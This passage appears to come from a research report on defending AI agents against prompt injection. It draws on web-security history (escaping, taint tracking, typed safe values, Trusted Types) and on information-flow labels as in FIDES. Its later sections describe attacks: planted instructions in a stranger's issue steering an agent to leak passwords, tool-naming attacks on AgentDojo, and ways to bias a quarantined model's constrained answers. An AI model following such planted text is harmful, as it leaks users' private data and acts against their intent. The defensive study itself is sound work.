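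Text could also keep a "safe" mark after a change that made it unsafe. If a program changes a SafeBuffer, the new text may contain anything, so Rails has to remove the mark. Ubuntu's *CVE-2011-2197* (2011) describes a flaw in which `sub`, a method that replaces part of a string, changed the text but left the mark in place. Twelve years later, Ruby on Rails' *[CVE-2023-28120] Possible XSS Security Vulnerability in SafeBuffer#bytesplice* reported the same problem with a method that was new in Ruby 3.2. Rails treated new strings as unsafe by default, but a changed string kept its existing mark unless the method that changed it was on Rails' list of methods that change strings.

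### When the default applies the wrong treatment

Anderson was right to ask which kind of escaping the framework would apply, because HTML escaping alone doesn't protect the link in the second line of the blog template. If a link address begins with `javascript:`, the browser runs the rest as code when somebody clicks it, and such an address can contain none of the characters that HTML escaping replaces. The link could therefore still run a script after Django automatically escaped `{{ homepage }}`. A safe template also has to check how the address begins and accept only known types such as `http:`.

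The right escaping for a piece of text depends on its context, meaning where it appears in the page. Text inside a script needs JavaScript escaping. Text inside a click handler, which is JavaScript within an HTML attribute, needs JavaScript escaping and then HTML escaping. HTML escaping alone gives no protection there because the browser undoes it before running the JavaScript.

In 2011, only seven of 14 widely used web frameworks sanitized any output automatically. Four of these, including Django, sanitized it the same way in every context. The other three (GWT, Ctemplate and ClearSilver) detected the context and sanitized the output to match. Nine of the 14 had no sanitization functions, automatic or manual, for anything beyond ordinary HTML and URLs. Eight large PHP applications, including WordPress and MediaWiki, put outside text into more kinds of context than most of the frameworks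 could handle. They also applied different rules to different users in the same context. For example, WordPress lets bloggers put images in posts but doesn't let anonymous commenters put them in comments.

In ten randomly chosen Django applications, between 14.8% and 33.6% of each application's outputs were in contexts where Django's default treatment was the wrong one. That is an upper limit on the danger, because an attacker may not have controlled all of those values, and developers had added their own cleaning in most of these cases. However, that cleaning again depended on developers remembering a call each time. It is somewhat reassuring that developers had exempted few outputs from escaping, marking only about 3% of the 1,649 outputs as safe, and no more than 9% in any one application.

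Anderson's warning about a false sense of security was therefore partly right. Uniform escaping protected most of the outputs that developers would otherwise have had to remember to escape, but a developer who trusted it completely would have left some links and scripts vulnerable.

### Choosing the treatment automatically

A program can find the context in the blog template by reading it from top to bottom. This is harder in real templates, which contain conditions and loops and insert other templates. A value might form the start of a URL if a condition holds and a search term within the URL if it doesn't, and the two uses need different treatment.

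One solution is to parse the page while the server builds it, which is accurate but slow. *Context-Sensitive Auto-Sanitization in Web Templating Languages Using Type Qualifiers* (Samuel, Saxena and Song, 2011) describes a method that does most of the analysis when the template is compiled. It adds a context type qualifier to each value's type to record where the value can safely appear. Every outside value starts as `UNSAFE`. The compiler follows each path through the template, works out the context at each output, and inserts the cleaning function that makes an unsafe value safe for that context. If two templates insert a third in different contexts, the compiler makes a separate copy for each context.

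Samuel and colleagues tested the method on 1,035 templates from Google's commercial applications, written in its Closure template language. After copying, the templates had 1,348 outputs, and the compiler found a suitable treatment for all of them without changing the templates. Google's developers had already cleaned these outputs by hand and audited them well, so the researchers could compare the compiler's choices with the developers'. The choices matched in all but 21 cases, where the developers had used a stricter function than necessary.

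Plain HTML escaping would have been enough for 982 of the outputs, or 72%. The other 366 needed something else, which for 231 of them was a check on a web address, as in the second line of the blog template.

| Method | Outputs protected | Extra time in three browsers | Extra time on a Java server |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML escaping everywhere | 72% | 2.5% to 9.6% | None measurable |
| Parsing each page as it is built | 100% | 78% to 425% | 510% |
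| Context type qualifiers | 100% | 3% to 9.6% | None measurable |

These templates did little except join text together, so the slower method would make less difference to the overall speed of a complete application. The result still removes one argument for a uniform default, since the correct treatment took hardly any longer than the crude one.

The guarantee covers only the template itself. Samuel and colleagues assume that the cleaning functions are correct and that other code puts the finished text where the template's author intended. The second assumption fails in some applications. In the forum software phpBB, the server escaped text properly, but a script in the browser later read the unescaped version back and inserted it into the page as HTML. None of the 14 frameworks protected against this kind of mistake in 2011. Trusted Types, a later browser feature, adds a check when a script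 tries to insert text into a page as HTML.

### PHP's magic quotes

PHP's developers turned on a setting called `magic_quotes_gpc` by default and later removed it. According to *What are Magic Quotes*, the setting put a backslash before every quotation mark, backslash and null character in data that arrived with a web request. PHP's designers wanted to protect beginners from SQL injection.

Shiflett (2005), in *Magic Quotes*, argued that the approach was wrong because it escaped data on input. When a request arrives, PHP can't determine where the data will be used. If a visitor enters the name O'Brien, PHP changes it to `O\'Brien`. That may work in a database query that puts the name in quotation marks, but in an email the recipient sees a stray backslash. If the program puts a comment in a web page, the setting gives no protection against XSS, because it doesn't escape `<`. It was unreliable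 even for databases. *Improvements for PHP application portability in PHP.next* notes that it ignored differences between database systems and failed for numbers, which queries often contain without quotation marks.

Shiflett thought that magic quotes made applications less secure overall. When a developer forgets to escape input, a name like O'Brien normally causes a database error, which leads the developer to the bug. Magic quotes hid that error, so the bug stayed in the code.

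PHP also didn't record which backslashes it had added, so a program couldn't tell them from backslashes the visitor had typed. Programs meant for many sites had to check whether magic quotes were on, remove the backslashes if they were, and escape the data again for its real destination. When Kaplan-Moss refused to give Django a global setting, he recalled from his own PHP work that a site could install a forum that needed magic quotes off and then a blog that needed them on.

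Removing the default was risky too. Olson (2008), in *Request for Comments*, proposed deprecating magic quotes but worried about a sudden change from on to off. Convissor (2011), in *Request for Comments*, wrote that some people depended on the setting without knowing it. PHP showed its deprecation warning only to people who had explicitly turned the setting on, so those who had kept the default did not see it. Convissor proposed withdrawing the feature gradually over several versions, but PHP's developers removed it in version 5.4.

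Magic quotes and Rails's SafeBuffer were both on by default, but Rails kept the original text and escaped it only just before writing the page, when the destination was known to be HTML.

### Did the new defaults reduce vulnerabilities?

The evidence is weak. None of the studies below follows the same applications before and after a change of default, and total counts of vulnerabilities are inconclusive. *Riding out DOMsday* (Melicher, Das and colleagues, 2018) still described XSS as the most frequently reported vulnerability in web applications more than ten years after Django's change. But the web had grown, and more of the flaws were in scripts that run in the browser, where server templates can't prevent them. David C credits better defaults and methods with making SQL injection rare after a peak around 2010, but this is an expert's account of a different attack, and he gives no figures.

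The closest evidence comes from comparisons between frameworks. Peguero, Zhang and Cheng (2018), in *An Empirical Study of the Framework Impact on the Security of JavaScript*, looked for XSS in open-source applications that used three template engines. Peguero (2021), in *Impact of Frameworks on Security of JavaScript Applications*, gives the results for 170 projects. With AngularJS, which has a built-in defence on by default, 12% of projects were vulnerable, compared with 38% for Jade/Pug and 43% for EJS, where developers had to write a cleaning function or find one in a library.

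The difference is large, but the developers chose their own engines, so those who chose AngularJS may have differed in other ways. All the projects were blogs or similar sites that had to display HTML written by users. Escaping everything would break such a site, so the study compares ways of cleaning HTML and provides little evidence about ordinary text.

In Peguero's other comparison, building a defence into the framework made almost no difference when developers still had to turn it on. The comparison covered defences against cross-site request forgery, in which one website makes a visitor's browser send unwanted commands to another. The Sails framework has a built-in defence that is off by default, and seven of 107 Sails projects used it. Express needs a plugin for the same purpose, and six of 109 Express projects used one.

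Finifter and Wagner's *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security* offers better evidence about forgetting. The researchers found 91 vulnerabilities in nine versions of the same web application, each built by a different professional team. In 30 cases, a manual defence that the team had used correctly elsewhere in the program would have prevented the flaw. These developers already knew how to use the defence, so more training would probably not have helped much. The study can't show what automatic escaping would have achieved, because none of the frameworks the teams used had it.

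There is good evidence that developers forget manual calls and leave optional defences off, so default escaping probably prevented many XSS holes. But nobody can apply a percentage from this history to agents.

### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

Escaping works because HTML has a grammar, with fixed rules that browsers use to determine whether a `<` starts a tag. The sequence `&lt;` never starts one, whatever words surround it. Each context can therefore have a correct way to escape text, and a compiler can choose it.

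Natural-language instructions have no such grammar. No particular character turns a sentence in a bug report into a command, so a framework has nothing to replace. David C warns against filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. Encoding a passage, as spotlighting does, looks more like escaping, but a model that can decode the passage can also follow instructions in it. For agents, there is no table like the one above that shows 100% for the right cleaning function.

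The rest of the Rails design carries over. A framework can treat every outside string as untrusted until a developer endorses it, give the endorsement a name that reviewers can search for, and run its check at the sink, where it is clear what the data will affect. David C relays a simple rule for that check from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent that has just read a stranger's bug report could then do only what the stranger could do. This rule requires a reliable label but doesn't depend on making the report harmless.

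The check will disrupt more work in agent frameworks than escaping did on the web. An escaped comment is still readable, so most Django developers lost nothing by leaving the default alone, which may be why they exempted so few outputs. An agent framework can't neutralize a suspicious tool call in the same way. It has to block the call, ask somebody or let it through, and the first two interrupt the user. Agent developers will therefore have more reason to exempt calls from the check than Django developers had to exempt outputs from escaping.

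## What do trust labels enforced by types add?

Rails checks a string's safety mark only at run time, when text reaches the page. A statically typed language can catch some labeling mistakes earlier. Programmers give trusted text its own type, and the compiler rejects any program that passes ordinary text to a dangerous operation. Google's security engineers have used this method for more than a decade and have published figures on the results. Before that, Perl and Ruby used simpler labels that existed only at run time.

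### Perl's taint mode

A Perl programmer turns on taint mode by starting a script with the `-T` flag, and the mode stays on until the script ends. The interpreter treats all outside data as tainted, including command-line arguments and environment variables. According to *perlsec*, the security page of Perl's manual, a program may not use such data to affect anything outside itself, "at least, not by accident".

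The SEI, a software research institute, explains in its Perl guidance that the taint belongs to the value, not the variable that holds it. If a script joins a fixed folder name to a file name from a web form, the combined path is tainted too. When a tainted value reaches an operation such as `system()`, which runs a shell command, the interpreter stops the script with a fatal error. The programmer has to sanitize the value first, which removes the taint.

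Perl's mechanism is therefore opt-in, but its labels are default-on. Someone has to set the flag, after which Perl automatically marks outside data such as web form input. A script can't turn on taint mode partway through because, as *Practical mod_perl* explains, it is then too late to mark all the outside data. An agent framework would have the same problem if a developer added labeling mid-conversation, since the earlier messages would have no labels.

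### Ruby's taint flag

Ruby borrowed the idea from Perl. It was supposed to mark input as tainted, and programmers called `untaint` on a value once they had checked it. The global variable `$SAFE` set how strictly Ruby treated tainted values.

In 2008, before Rails escaped text by default, two developers tried to use this flag to protect Rails templates. Cognitect's *Is your Rails app XSS safe?* describes how they installed SafeErb, a plugin that raised an error when a template tried to display a tainted string. They chose a small application whose tests ran every line of its templates, and got a few dozen errors. Many came from Rails' own helpers. The functions that draw form fields returned tainted strings, so every call needed `.untaint` after it. `url_for`, which builds links, returned a tainted string only sometimes.

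Some of the alarms were justified. The warning about `number_with_delimiter`, which puts commas into large numbers, looked like another false alarm until the developers read the helper's code and found that it escaped nothing. A script passed in place of a number would come out intact. They nevertheless patched the helpers in bulk so that their output always counted as untainted, which silenced the real warnings along with the false ones. They knew this did not make the application safe, but they wanted their tests to pass and put off fixing the helpers.

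In 2019, Naruse's *Remove $SAFE, taint and trust* proposed dropping the feature. A short test program showed that Rack, the interface between Ruby web servers and applications, left the query string untainted. Visitors can put anything in this part of a web address, but Ruby trusted any value without the taint flag, so developers who relied on the flag had no protection against such input. Sinks had a similar gap. In an earlier discussion, Ruby's *Feature #5455*, one developer pointed out that anyone who depended on `$SAFE` would have to check that every third-party C extension respected it.

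The feature also made Ruby check both strings for taint whenever a program joined them, and it had caused several vulnerabilities of its own. Few people defended it. One developer admitted to using the flag for an unrelated purpose, to record whether an object had changed. When Ruby's developers removed the strictest `$SAFE` level some years earlier, Maeda named only one application that used it (*Remove $SAFE*).

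Ruby has treated every object as untainted since version 2.7, according to Saeloun's *Ruby 2.7 removes taint checking mechanism* (2020). In that version, the `taint` and `untaint` methods still existed but did nothing, and Ruby warned about them only in verbose mode. A program that depended on them would have kept running without taint checking.

### A type for safe text

*Securing the Tangled Web* (Kern, 2014) describes the opposite approach, which Google's security team developed to prevent XSS. Programmers give safe text its own type instead of marking dangerous strings. They treat every ordinary string as dangerous, wherever it came from, and the sink accepts only the safe type.

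A value of type `SafeHtml`, for example, is text that will not run an attacker's script when a browser displays it as HTML. A `SafeUrl` value is similarly safe to use as a link, which rules out the `javascript:` address that plain HTML escaping missed in the blog template. Kern calls this kind of guarantee a type contract. A program usually can't test whether a string satisfies the contract, so experts review the small amount of code that creates values of the type.

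Suppose that a page displays a reader's comment, and that whoever wrote `loadComment` forgot that strangers write comments. With a taint flag, the code might look like this:

```
const comment = loadComment(id);    // nobody marked this as tainted
showUnlessTainted(box, comment);    // runs, and displays any script in it
```

With types, in TypeScript, it might look like this:

```
declare function setHtml(box: Element, html: SafeHtml): void;

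const comment: string = loadComment(id);
setHtml(box, comment);                  // compile error: a string is not SafeHtml
setHtml(box, sanitizeHtml(comment));    // compiles
```

In the first version, a comment with no mark is treated as trusted, and nothing looks wrong until somebody attacks the page. In the second, nobody has to remember where comments come from, because `loadComment` returns a plain string and the sink doesn't accept plain strings.

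Rails' SafeBuffer already treated unmarked text as unsafe. Types add an earlier check that covers every path through the program, including error handling that no test runs. Google's safe values also can't change after they are created, which prevents a mistake that was possible with SafeBuffer, where text could keep its safe mark after a method had altered it.

The example works only if developers can't forge a `SafeHtml` value or write to the browser's `innerHTML` property directly. *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile* (Wang, Bangert and Kern, 2021) explains how Google prevents both. TypeScript normally accepts any object with the right structure, so the safe types have private properties that other code can't imitate. An addition to the compiler rejects direct uses of dangerous browser functions. It doesn't trace where the text came from, which keeps it fast enough for Google's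 enormous code base. It uses type information to avoid pointless errors. For example, it rejects an address in a `<script>` element, which could load an attacker's code, but not one in an `<img>` element, which can't in any modern browser.

Developers can obtain a safe value in four ways:

- They can write it as a constant in the program, where an attacker can't change it.
- They can pass outside text through a sanitizer, which removes anything executable.
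- They can fill in a template that chooses the right escaping for each context and does not let anyone switch it off.
- They can use a reviewed conversion, a function that gives any string the safe type without checking it. A security expert has to approve each use.

The same method works for databases. Kern's *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (2024) describes how Google's internal interface to its Spanner database accepts queries only as values of type `TrustedSqlString`. Developers assemble these values from constants and other trusted pieces, such as configuration files, using a builder that has no method for adding an ordinary string. They pass a visitor's name to the database as a parameter, so the apostrophe in a name like O'Brien doesn't need to be escaped.

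### Reviewed conversions

Kern's 2014 article uses the example of a profile page where users describe themselves with fonts, colors and links. Automatic escaping would display their HTML tags as text, so the developer switched it off for that field. Only an editor in the browser, which produced harmless HTML, was supposed to write to the field. But an attacker could bypass the editor and send anything to the server. Kern suggests such a bug could arise when front-end and back-end developers misunderstand who is responsible for cleaning the text.

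In the typed version, the field has type `SafeHtml` from the back-end server to the page, including when one server passes it to another. Only one small library creates the value, by sanitizing the stored text and then calling the conversion. A reviewer can read that library alone, without tracing every route a profile might take to a page.

*Trusted Types* (Ozmen, 2024), a talk about Google's practice, shows what a conversion looks like in code. The function `scriptSafeByReview` takes the string and a written justification, such as "Codepath only allowed for admins." Code that nobody has had time to rewrite uses a separate function with `legacyUnsafe` in its name, so reviewers can tell it apart from deliberate exceptions.

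Google's process requires a second person who specializes in security to approve a conversion, while a Rails developer can call `html_safe` on their own. The reviewer can still approve a conversion that is wrong.

### Results at Google

Kern's 2014 article and Wang and colleagues' 2021 study compare bug counts in individual products before and after those products adopted typed sinks. The table's first two rows cover all XSS bugs, and the last covers only DOM-based XSS, in which a script in the browser puts the attacker's text into the page.

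| Product | Before | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Application with more than 1,000 templates | 31 bugs in 2012 | 4 in the year to mid-2014 |
| Another of similar size, partly converted | 21 bugs | 9 bugs |
| One heavily developed web application | 10 bugs in the year before adoption | 2 during the year of adoption, 1 in the year after |

Drops this large are unlikely to be due to chance, but other changes may have contributed. Kern calls his figures anecdotal because training and code size also affect bug counts. The product in the last row belonged to one of the first teams to follow the rules strictly, so it may not be typical.

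Google made the compiler checks compulsory for all its JavaScript in early 2018. By the end of 2020, developers maintained more than a million JavaScript files, and fewer than 1% were exempt from any check. Over the same period, DOM-based XSS made up a shrinking share of the serious vulnerabilities that outsiders reported. A growing share of those XSS reports concerned old code that did not use the safe types, even though the amount of exempted code was falling. This shift toward old code is better evidence that the safe types helped than the overall decline is, since a general improvement in security would not obviously favor new code. It isn't conclusive, because outside researchers also had more time to search the old code.

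The exceptions created little work. Wang and colleagues counted an average of fewer than eight exemption requests a week between October 2018 and February 2019, while Google's central repository received about 10,000 JavaScript changes a week. Reviewers rejected some requests because an ordinary builder would work.

Kern's 2024 article covers the longest period. Around 2014, Google found tens of XSS vulnerabilities a year in each large application such as Gmail. By 2024, the annual number across all applications built on its hardened frameworks was in the low single digits, and the web version of Google Photos had never had one reported. Some of the remaining risk came from old components that were still exempt. Kern describes SQL injection as "essentially a nonissue" in Google's internal code.

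### Trusted Types in the browser

A compiler can check only the code it compiles. Trusted Types, which Google's engineers proposed as a web standard, moves the check into the browser. When a site turns it on, the browser raises an error if any script passes a plain string to a sink such as `innerHTML`, even if the script's supplier never used Google's compiler. Only policies, which are functions the site defines, can turn strings into trusted values. Chromium-based browsers have supported Trusted Types since 2020, and Wang (2025) announced it for Firefox 148 in *Intent to ship*. Every major browser engine has supported it since February 2026, according to web.dev's *February 2026 Baseline monthly digest* (2026), but each site still has to opt in by sending a header.

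*Adopting Trusted Types in Production Web Frameworks to Prevent DOM-Based Cross-Site Scripting* describes how Wang, Guðmundsson and Kotowicz made Angular compatible with Trusted Types. They used three methods to find places that passed plain strings to a sink. Analyzing the source code found 31, running Angular applications found 13 and running Angular's tests found two, with some overlap. They needed all three methods because Angular generates some of its code from templates. They also discovered a new vulnerability. Four engineers and an intern worked on the project part-time for about six months, but designing and writing the changes took only six weeks of that. When an application deliberately bypasses Angular's sanitizer, its strings go through a policy called `angular#unsafe-bypass`, which the site has to permit by name.

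By October 2024, about 400 Google applications enforced Trusted Types, and Ozmen reported that nobody had found DOM-based XSS in any of them. Guðmundsson (2021), in *Eliminating XSS by adopting Trusted Types*, had estimated from Google's bug-reward data that the feature prevents at least 61% of such flaws. That estimate covers bugs reported to Google, whereas Ozmen's finding covers applications that engineers had also rewritten to comply with Trusted Types. Those applications may still have flaws that nobody has found.

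The browser doesn't check what a policy does, so it accepts one that returns every string unchanged, which gives no protection. Policies are easier to get wrong outside Google. *Trust Me If You Can* (Roth, Gröber and colleagues, 2024) asked 13 web developers to add Trusted Types to a small application. Only seven produced a secure HTML sanitizer, and everyone who wrote one from scratch left it easy to bypass. Several reused their HTML sanitizer on JavaScript, where it changed the `<` in an ordinary loop to `&lt;` and broke the program.

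Almost all the evidence that typed sinks reduce vulnerabilities comes from Google, which built the tools and chose which products to describe. Outside researchers, whom Google pays for each flaw, supplied many of the bug reports, so the counts don't depend only on Google's own testing. Roth and colleagues worked independently of Google, but their study is small and measures how well people write policies, not how many vulnerabilities the policies prevent. A before-and-after comparison from another company would be more useful than another one from Google.

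### What types need in order to work

Typed labels protect a program only if its developers control every sink. Google's engineers read the HTML specifications by hand to list the dangerous functions, and Ozmen puts the number in browsers at about 60. The engineers also banned risky functions in widely used libraries, but they could not cover undocumented browser behavior. A determined developer can also fool TypeScript with a pair of type casts, and Wang, Bangert and Kern rely on code reviewers to notice such odd-looking code.

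Exceptions have to be few enough for someone to review properly. Google has few because escaping suits most text on a web page, as it does in Django.

Adopting these checks also requires a plan for existing code. When Google introduces a new check, its tools automatically exempt existing violations so that every program still compiles. Developers need the security team's approval to add exemptions. The product with ten bugs took about a year to clean up. Trusted Types has a report-only mode, in which the browser records violations without blocking anything. Outside libraries are the hardest code to fix. Ozmen describes sending fixes to open-source projects, waiting for their owners to accept them, and keeping fixed private copies in the meantime.

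Google could do all this because its code is in one repository with one build system, and every change needs a review. Ruby's developers had no such control over Rack or C extensions.

### How much of this an agent framework can do

No deployment of typed labels in an agent framework has produced evidence like Google's, so the comparison has to rest on these conditions.

A model's context window is a single sink that accepts any string. This makes enforcement easier in one respect, because a framework can route every message through one function instead of guarding 60. That function could accept only a type such as `LabeledText`, which holds text and a record of its source. OpenClaw's Grok search, which returned results without calling the wrapper, would then have failed to compile. The framework could itself label plain strings from tools as untrusted, so it would not depend on the tools'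 authors the way Ruby's taint flag depended on Rack. A developer could still bypass the function by calling the model provider's library directly. The framework's developers can forbid that in their own code, but not in applications that others build.

The type can guarantee that text has a label, but not that the text is harmless. `SafeHtml` is possible because an escaping function can make any input safe to insert into a page. No such function exists for a bug report in a prompt, so a type called `SafePrompt` would be misleading. The compiler would accept any wrapped text as safe, which would give developers more reason to trust it.

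The model's output is a plain string, so the type has been lost by the time the model requests a tool, which is when the important check happens. The function behind `post_comment` could require a `TrustedText` argument, but after the model has read a stranger's issue, no escaping function can make its output trusted. The framework therefore also needs a run-time label for the conversation.

Types can still supplement that run-time label. For instance, the function that registers a new tool could require a rule about untrusted contexts. The colleague who added an issue-closing tool to the triage agent without a rule would then have seen a compile error. This is probably the easiest improvement available, because it affects only the few lines that register each tool.

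Many agent frameworks are written in Python, which does not enforce type annotations when a program runs. Even in TypeScript, tool results often arrive as JSON, and the standard parser gives them the type `any`, which the compiler accepts in place of every other type, including `SafeHtml`. A framework would therefore also need a run-time check, for which Trusted Types is a good model. The function that adds messages to the context could raise an error whenever it received a plain string.

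Agent developers will probably want more exceptions than Google's did, and an open-source framework has no security team to review its users' code. The framework's developers can give conversions conspicuous names and require a written reason, but each company has to organize its own reviews. Types help with code review, which approves a piece of code for every future input. But an agent also needs people to approve individual texts, as when a maintainer endorses a bug report, and types don't help with that.

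Old code should cause less trouble than old memories. A framework can label the output of existing tools as untrusted without changing the tools, and use a report-only mode to show developers which actions it would block. A reviewer can also read an old source file and decide whether it is safe. But a summary that an agent saved before labeling began doesn't show who influenced it, so the framework would have to treat all such summaries as untrusted or delete them.

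## How does information-flow control label everything an agent reads?

Information-flow control provides the run-time labels that types can't. The framework labels all data, works out a label for whatever the model or a tool produces from it, and checks the labels before an action runs. Costa and colleagues described this method formally and built it into a research agent called FIDES. Microsoft's later middleware has the same name.

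### How labels combine

Integrity labels are T (trusted) or U (untrusted), and confidentiality labels are lists of permitted readers. The join of two labels is the least restrictive label that meets the restrictions of both.

The join is often summarized as "the most restrictive label wins", which is exact for integrity, but joining readers lists can give a result stricter than either input. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that answers Alex's email. Priya has sent Alex unreleased sales figures, and Marco has written to ask about them. A reply that draws on both emails has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent may not send it to Marco without asking, which prevents a leak even though nobody is attacking the agent.

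A full label is a pair, and the join works on each part separately. The least restrictive pair, (T, everyone), is the bottom of the lattice (⊥), so joining it with another label leaves that label unchanged. Developers who need more detail about integrity can use lists of possible writers, which the join combines by union.

Costa and colleagues add labels to the agent loop in five steps:

1. The system message and the user's task start with the label ⊥, unless the developer chooses another.
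2. When the program sends the conversation to the model, the reply gets the join of the labels of everything sent.
3. When the reply requests a tool, the program compares the labels of the call and its arguments with a policy. It runs the tool only if the policy allows the call.
4. The tool's result gets the join of the labels of the call, its arguments and all data the tool may have read. Anything the tool may have written gets the same label.
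5. The program adds the result to the conversation and joins the two labels.

Step 2 is cautious because precise tracking through a language model is still an open challenge, according to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025). Step 4 also covers memory. A note the triage agent writes after reading a stranger's issue is still untrusted when the agent reads it the next day, if the storage keeps the label.

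### One run of the triage agent

Suppose a stranger has filed a public issue in a repository. The repository also contains deployment notes, which Ana, Ben and Chris may read, and a password file, which Ana, Ben and Dee may read. Only maintainers can edit these two files, so both are trusted.

| Step | Label at the source | Conversation label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks the agent to handle the issue | (T, everyone) | (T, everyone) |
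| `read_issue` fetches the issue | (U, everyone) | (U, everyone) |
| `read_file` fetches the deployment notes | (T, {Ana, Ben, Chris}) | (U, {Ana, Ben, Chris}) |
| `read_file` fetches the password file | (T, {Ana, Ben, Dee}) | (U, {Ana, Ben}) |

The agent now requests `post_comment`. FIDES has two basic rules for such a call. The trusted-action rule allows a call only if its label is T. The permitted-flow rule allows a call to send data only if every recipient is on the data's readers list. This call breaks both rules, because the conversation is untrusted and a public comment reaches people other than Ana and Ben.

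The rules differ if the planted text tells the agent to send the passwords to Ana in a private message. The permitted-flow rule allows the message because Ana may read everything the agent has read, while the trusted-action rule blocks it. The permitted-flow rule limits the damage an attacker can do but does not stop the attacker from steering the agent.

A developer can require an action to pass both rules or just one. In their tests, Costa and colleagues let the agent send an email or chat message if the message passed either rule. They reasoned that in a trusted context, the user presumably intended to share the data, even with someone not on the list.

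The conversation label can only tighten. In a project with *n* possible readers, the label can tighten at most *n* + 1 times, once for integrity and once for each reader it loses. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves that reading more data can never unblock a call that failed one of these rules. A single label for the whole conversation therefore soon blocks useful work. After reading one issue, the triage agent can't use `write_file` again, even to correct a typo the user pointed out. After reading the deployment notes as well, it can't publicly thank the stranger for the report.

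### Keeping untrusted text in variables

FIDES avoids much of this blocking by keeping untrusted text out of the planner's conversation. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares each field's label with the conversation's label. If adding a field would make the conversation's label more restrictive, FIDES stores the field's contents in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.

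For example, `read_issue` might return an issue number and a date, which GitHub generates, and a title and body, which the stranger wrote. The planner sees the number and the date, but variable names such as `#read_issue-result-0.body#` replace the title and body. The conversation keeps the label (T, everyone), and the variables have the label (U, everyone).

The planner can use a variable's name as an argument to another tool. FIDES replaces the name with the variable's contents just before the call, and the contents keep their label. A trusted call can therefore have an untrusted argument, and the policy can set a different rule for each argument. The rule for `write_file` could require a trusted file path but accept untrusted contents for files in a notes folder. For a build script, it should require trusted contents too.

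The trusted-action rule in the researchers' tests checked the label of the call but not its arguments. A triage agent with that rule could copy a stranger's text into any file the user named, including a build script.

How well variables work depends on what the planner needs to know. Three requests to the triage agent illustrate the difference:

- "Save the text of issue 12 in the notes folder." The planner can pass the variable to `write_file` without seeing the text.
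- "Save a summary of issue 12 in the notes folder." A quarantined model can read the text and put the summary in a new variable, which the planner passes on.
- "If issue 12 reports a bug, add it to the bug list." The planner has to learn something about the text before it can choose its next step.

Costa and colleagues call tasks of the last kind data-dependent. The planner can reveal a variable with a tool called `inspect`, but this adds the text to the conversation and joins its label with the conversation's label, so the agent again has a single untrusted context.

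### A quarantined model as controlled endorsement

For data-dependent tasks, the planner can query the quarantined model and restrict the form of the answer. The triage agent, for example, might limit it to "bug", "question" or "feature request". Constrained decoding enforces the restriction by allowing only output in that form, so the stranger's words can't appear in the answer.

FIDES records the form of the data in a third part of the label. The forms make another lattice, ordered by how much information they can carry, with yes-or-no answers at the bottom, then choices from a fixed list, then free text. A policy can accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer where it would refuse an untrusted string. This is a limited endorsement, because the developer lets outside data influence an action, but only by one bit.

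An attacker can still choose among the permitted answers. As Kravchenko and colleagues point out, restricting the form of an answer does not make it true. A stranger could word a feature request so that the quarantined model calls it a bug, which does little harm, but could do more harm if the question were whether to approve a refund. And if an agent asks ten questions with three possible answers each, an attacker who controls every answer can choose among 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, so a developer has to consider the whole sequence of questions before endorsing the answers.

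The quarantined model can also write a misleading summary. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that contains instructions to leave the summary empty. The planner never reads those instructions, and the policy blocks the result only if it requires the message itself to be trusted.

### What taint tracking can and cannot enforce

Costa and colleagues show that their loop can enforce explicit secrecy, which means that the agent's tool calls never copy private data into a public place. More precisely, if two copies of the agent's world differ only in their private data, running the same sequence of tool calls in both must leave their public parts the same.

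However, the property doesn't cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of calls. Suppose the user asks the triage agent to close an issue if a private plan schedules a fix for it. Closing an issue sends no text, so the permitted-flow rule has no data to check, but anyone who sees the issue close learns something about the plan.

Non-interference, a stronger property, would rule this out. It requires everything an outsider can see, including which tools the agent calls, to be independent of the private data. Costa and colleagues considered it too restrictive for an agent, because enforcing it would mean blocking nearly every tool that can change something public as soon as the agent had read anything private.

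The loop can also enforce safety properties, which are rules that a program can check against the history so far, such as "never publish a release before the tests have passed".

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, prove a form of non-interference for agents written in a small programming language of their own. The proof covers agents that generate and run code, and the proof checker Lean has verified it. It permits one kind of leak, in which private data may affect whether a program finishes. The language stops some programs that FIDES would run. For instance, it raises an error if a program adds a message to a public conversation only when a secret has a certain value.

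A tracker can easily miss a flow. Suppose a program sets a public variable to "yes", then changes it to "no" unless a secret condition holds. A tracker that marks the variable as secret only when the change happens will leave "yes" marked as public, even though "yes" reveals the secret as clearly as "no" does. Garby and colleagues found this mistake in CaMeL, a dual-model agent.

Taint tracking doesn't cover several other problems. An attacker may learn something from the timing of the agent's actions. The model may misunderstand the user even when all the data is trusted. Planted text may also change what the agent tells the user without causing any tool call. FIDES labels such an answer as untrusted, so an interface could warn the user, but its policies don't block the answer.

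### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, travel, banking and Slack applications. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 36 attacker goals. Each attack puts instructions for one attacker goal into data that the agent will read. The researchers used an attack that names the tools the agent should call, because this type of attack had worked best against OpenAI's GPT-4o. They averaged their results over five runs.

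Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent using GPT-4o. FIDES reduced this to 21 by hiding text in variables. The remaining attacks succeeded because the planner sometimes revealed a variable and followed the instructions inside. An existing defence that selects the tools needed for each task before the agent starts did about as well, with 20. With policy checks, no attacks succeeded against either FIDES or the ordinary agent.

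That zero needs some explanation. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks and 20 against the ordinary agent with checks. The researchers reviewed the successes by hand and discounted three kinds:

- AgentDojo sometimes counted an attack as successful because the agent requested a tool, although the policy had blocked the call.
- Some attackers' goals did not break the policy, such as adding a calendar event with no other participants.
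- Some attacks changed only the agent's answer, for instance by making it recommend a particular destination.

Discounting blocked calls is clearly right, but the other two kinds are harder to discount because the attacker did get the agent to do something the user hadn't asked for. The zero means no attack broke the policies the researchers had written.

AgentDojo doesn't supply labels, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. For example, if an attack used the body of any email, they treated all email bodies as untrusted. The experiment therefore tests the tracking and the policies when source labels cover every attack in the benchmark, but not whether a developer could have chosen those labels without seeing the attacks.

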